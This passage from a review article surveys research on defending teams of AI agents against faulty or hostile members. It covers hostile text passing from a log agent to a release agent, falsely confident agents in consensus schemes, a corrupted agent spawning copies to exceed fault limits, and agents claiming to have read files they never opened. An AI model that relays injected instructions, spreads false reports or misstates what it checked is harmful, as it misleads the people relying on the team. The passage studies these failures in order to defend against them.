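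Hostile text read by one agent can lead another to cause harm. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of agent teams, describes attacks in which hostile text passes through honest agents until it reaches one with access to a powerful tool. In the shop, the log agent might copy an attacker's text into its summary, and the release agent might then obey it. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the text can remain in shared memory and affect agents later, which makes it hard to restore the team to a safe state.

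The damage from such attacks is difficult to measure consistently, and Yang and colleagues list comparable measurements among the field's open problems. They also warn that communication between agents may not be the cause of a team's failure, since a single agent might have obeyed the same text. One test is to cut the link between the agents and see whether the harm still occurs. Jamshidi's runs with corrupted agents measure how far false claims spread once an attacker controls an agent, but not how often an attacker would gain that control.

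### Scoring other agents' answers

Lee and colleagues call their version of the discard rule Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent answers a question, then uses its own model to score its answer and its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1. It discards up to F of the answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest, and revises its answer using the rest. Suppose F is 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. It discards the last three and keeps the other three, including the one it scored 0.6.

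The researchers compared this with a method by Zheng and colleagues in which agents state their own confidence and the team favours the most confident answers. Each test had seven agents, each connected to all the others. In the MATH-500 and AIME tests, four were strong, two were weaker and one was hostile. In the HMMT test, four were honest and ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other three were hostile. The hostile agents gave a weak model's answers and claimed complete confidence.

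| Accuracy before and after exchanging answers | Receivers score answers | Senders state their confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, weaker honest agents | 42% → 55% | 44% → 47% |
| MATH-500, stronger honest agents | 68% → 72% | 68% → 47% |
| AIME 2025, weaker honest agents | 67% → 72% | 62% → 0% |
| AIME 2025, stronger honest agents | 74% → 67% | 78% → 0% |
| HMMT 2025, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 93% | 100% → 10% |

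Having the receiver do the scoring limited the damage. But the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had solved every problem before they exchanged answers, so they would have done better to ignore one another. The method was more useful on MATH-500, where both groups of honest agents improved.

It also takes many calls to a language model, n(1 + 2T) for n agents and T rounds. Seven agents and six rounds need 91 calls, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

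On a suitably connected network where each agent has at most F unreliable neighbours, the method guarantees that an agent scores every answer it keeps at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent. This does not guarantee that the answers it keeps are correct. A confidently wrong agent may give the right answers low scores and discard them, a weakness that Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

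### Can a team tolerate six faulty agents out of seven?

Zheng and colleagues claim that teams of AI agents can tolerate far more dishonest members than the Byzantine generals problem allows. With unsigned messages, seven generals can tolerate only two traitors. In the most extreme tests Zheng and colleagues ran, only one of seven agents was honest, yet teams often reached the right answer.

The tests do not contradict that limit, because the agents faced an easier problem. The generals have to agree on an order that they can learn only from messages. Zheng and colleagues' agents answered mathematics and safety questions that each could work out alone, so they could recognize a good answer by its content even if only one agent gave it.

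Many of the "malicious" agents also gave correct answers. The honest agent used a stronger model than the other six. In one mathematics test, average accuracy before any exchange was 70 per cent. The honest agent could account for at most 14 points of this, so the other six must have been right about two-thirds of the time. The researchers used only ten questions for each type of task, and chose them to separate strong models from weak ones.

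In the most successful version, only one of the seven agents was right at the start, but all seven were right after exchanging answers on a fully connected network. This version used a classifier that estimated from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. The researchers had trained it on answers marked right or wrong, so they had an automatic checker for that type of question. When the agents stated their own confidence instead, they chose the right answer to only 30 per cent of the safety questions on the same network.

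Such a classifier might also help with single-witness reports if it could detect lying as well as wrong answers, but these tests did not cover that.

Limits based on the share of faulty agents also assume that team membership is controlled. Yang and colleagues point out that some agents can start new ones. When messages are unsigned, a team of ten can tolerate three corrupted agents. If one corrupted agent starts four copies of itself, five of the 14 agents are corrupted, but a team of 14 can tolerate only four.

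### Trusting confident or reliable agents

Stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy even when no agent lies. In Jamshidi's experiment, GPT-5.3 was 90 per cent confident on average but right 78 per cent of the time, while Qwen3.8-Max was 89 per cent confident and right 86 per cent of the time. A team that gave more weight to confident agents would have favoured the less accurate model.

Jamshidi instead weighted agents by their record, using

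w = 1 / (1 + λH)

where H is the share of an agent's recent claims that a checker found false and λ sets how severely errors count. If λ is 5 and a fifth of an agent's claims were false, its weight falls to one half. Jamshidi tested this alone and together with two other defences. One checked claims against an outside source, and the other temporarily excluded agents with too many false claims. The table shows results under attack.

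| Defence | False claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 81.2% |
| Exclusion only | 10.4% | 82.9% |
| Weighting by record only | 9.7% | 83.6% |
| Outside checking only | 8.9% | 84.4% |
| All three | 7.2% | 86.7% |

The combined defence raised the cost per question by about 17 per cent over an undefended team, but that team already cost six times as much as a single agent.

Weighting agents by their record depends on the checker to establish that record. When Jamshidi corrupted the checker, false claims still made up 9.2 per cent of the total with all three defences in place. An agent could also keep a high weight by telling the truth until a lie mattered, as a dishonest vehicle can. Better weighting does little about errors that models share. In Kohli's tests, standard methods, including giving more weight to accurate models, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between what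 the actual vote achieved and what independent voters would have achieved.

### Checking a claim before others use it

The timing of a check can matter as much as who does it. Becker and colleagues added an agent that listed unsupported claims before the team voted. This changed 2 to 25 per cent of final answers but never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 points on moral questions for two of the three models. The researchers suggest that the check came too late, because the other agents had already committed to answers.

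Huang and colleagues had more success with an Inspector, an extra agent that reviewed and corrected messages between the others. They combined it with a Challenger method, in which they instructed every agent to question what it received. In the best case, the combination recovered 96.4 per cent of the performance lost because of the faulty agent. The tasks were also easier to check, since an inspector can often find a programming error by reading the code.

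The defence that needed the least computation was a sentence warning agents that the extra information might be unreliable, which required no additional model calls. When all three of Becker and colleagues' agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points if they voted and up to 28 if the last speaker decided. It caused no statistically clear loss of accuracy when the passage was true. When only one agent was misled, the warning helped in some tests, but not where the others already outvoted that agent. It probably works by making agents rely more on what they already know. If they know nothing about the subject, it may only make them doubt true and false reports equally.

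An agent can also look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, and an agent can detect this without knowing the answer. If two models each accept both statements, they must have made the same error. This method cannot detect a model that consistently gets the comparison backwards. In the researchers' tests, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the contradiction check could prove that at least 11 per cent were.

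A check against the real system does not share the models' errors in the same way. In the shop, the release agent could make a small test payment instead of asking another model whether the log agent's report sounds plausible. The test takes time and requires permission to use the payment system, and it can still miss a fault if the test payment works while customers' cards do not.

### Recording where a claim came from

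Besides preventing double counting, a record of provenance would let a team find every conclusion that depended on a source it no longer trusted. This would help when false testimony remains in the discussion after its author has left, as in the turnip experiment.

Yang and colleagues explain how this record disappears when agents summarise, translate or delegate. The log agent might receive "the monitoring service reports no failures" and write "no failures found" in its summary. The release agent would then think the log agent had read the logs. Each step looks reasonable, but the release agent no longer knows what evidence it has.

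Keeping the record makes messages longer and requires every agent to preserve it, and the record cannot show that the original observation was true. None of the experiments described here tested provenance tracking on its own, so the case for using it with language-model agents rests mainly on the theory.

### Separating agents and their memories

Isolating agents limits how far a wrong report or hostile instruction can spread. Jamshidi's method excluded an agent when its share of false claims passed a threshold. With a threshold of 20 per cent, it excluded an average of 1.2 of the six agents, and the team's accuracy was 86.7 per cent. A threshold of 10 per cent excluded an average of 1.9 agents and reduced false claims further, but accuracy fell to 84.1 per cent because the team also lost agents that could have given right answers. The loss would be greater if an excluded agent were the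 only one with access to a log, just as it is when a defence wrongly excludes an honest vehicle with a unique view.

In their survey, Jing and colleagues favour limits that apply before anyone has identified a bad agent. Developers can divide shared memory so that each agent reads and changes only the parts it needs, and give powerful tools to as few agents as possible. Jing and colleagues suggest that these limits may stay effective longer than filters that look for suspicious text, but they report no measurements of the effect.

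The shop could restrict the log agent to sending the release agent one number, the count of failed payments in the last hour. An attacker could not send a command through that field but could still send a false number. The restriction would also stop the log agent from reporting an unexpected problem, such as customers being charged twice. Agents in the HiddenBench experiments already failed mainly because they did not share enough information, so limiting messages this way may block injected commands but cause more failures of that kind.

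### Evidence from agent teams in everyday use

The evidence above comes from controlled tests in which researchers introduced most of the faults and usually knew the right answer. These tests can show that a false claim spreads under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions arise in a company's software. None of them measured how often agent teams produce wrong reports in everyday use. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work from 2022 to 2025, describes research on the risks of interaction between agents as "largely exploratory".

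Some errors have appeared without anyone planting them. In the log-review test by Wu and colleagues, agents made claims about files they had not opened, which is one way a false report could start in ordinary work. Becker and colleagues cite another error, from digital forensics. An examiner's reading of file time stamps depended on an unsupported assumption about Windows 10, and most of the models asked to review the reading agreed with it, although they knew enough to object. Those models worked alone, so the case does not show how the error would spread through a team.

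Deployed teams may also behave differently from the fixed teams in most experiments. Yang and colleagues note that deployed agents can start other agents, change whom they communicate with and hand over permissions while they work. To explain a failure, investigators would need to know which agents existed at the time, what each had read and who had permission to act. Jing and colleagues describe early research on tracing a failure to the agent, message and step that caused it. Air accident investigators could do this for Überlingen because they had detailed recordings. A developer could keep similar records for an agent team, but a log of only the final messages would not show whether the first wrong report came from a mistake, a false document or an attack.
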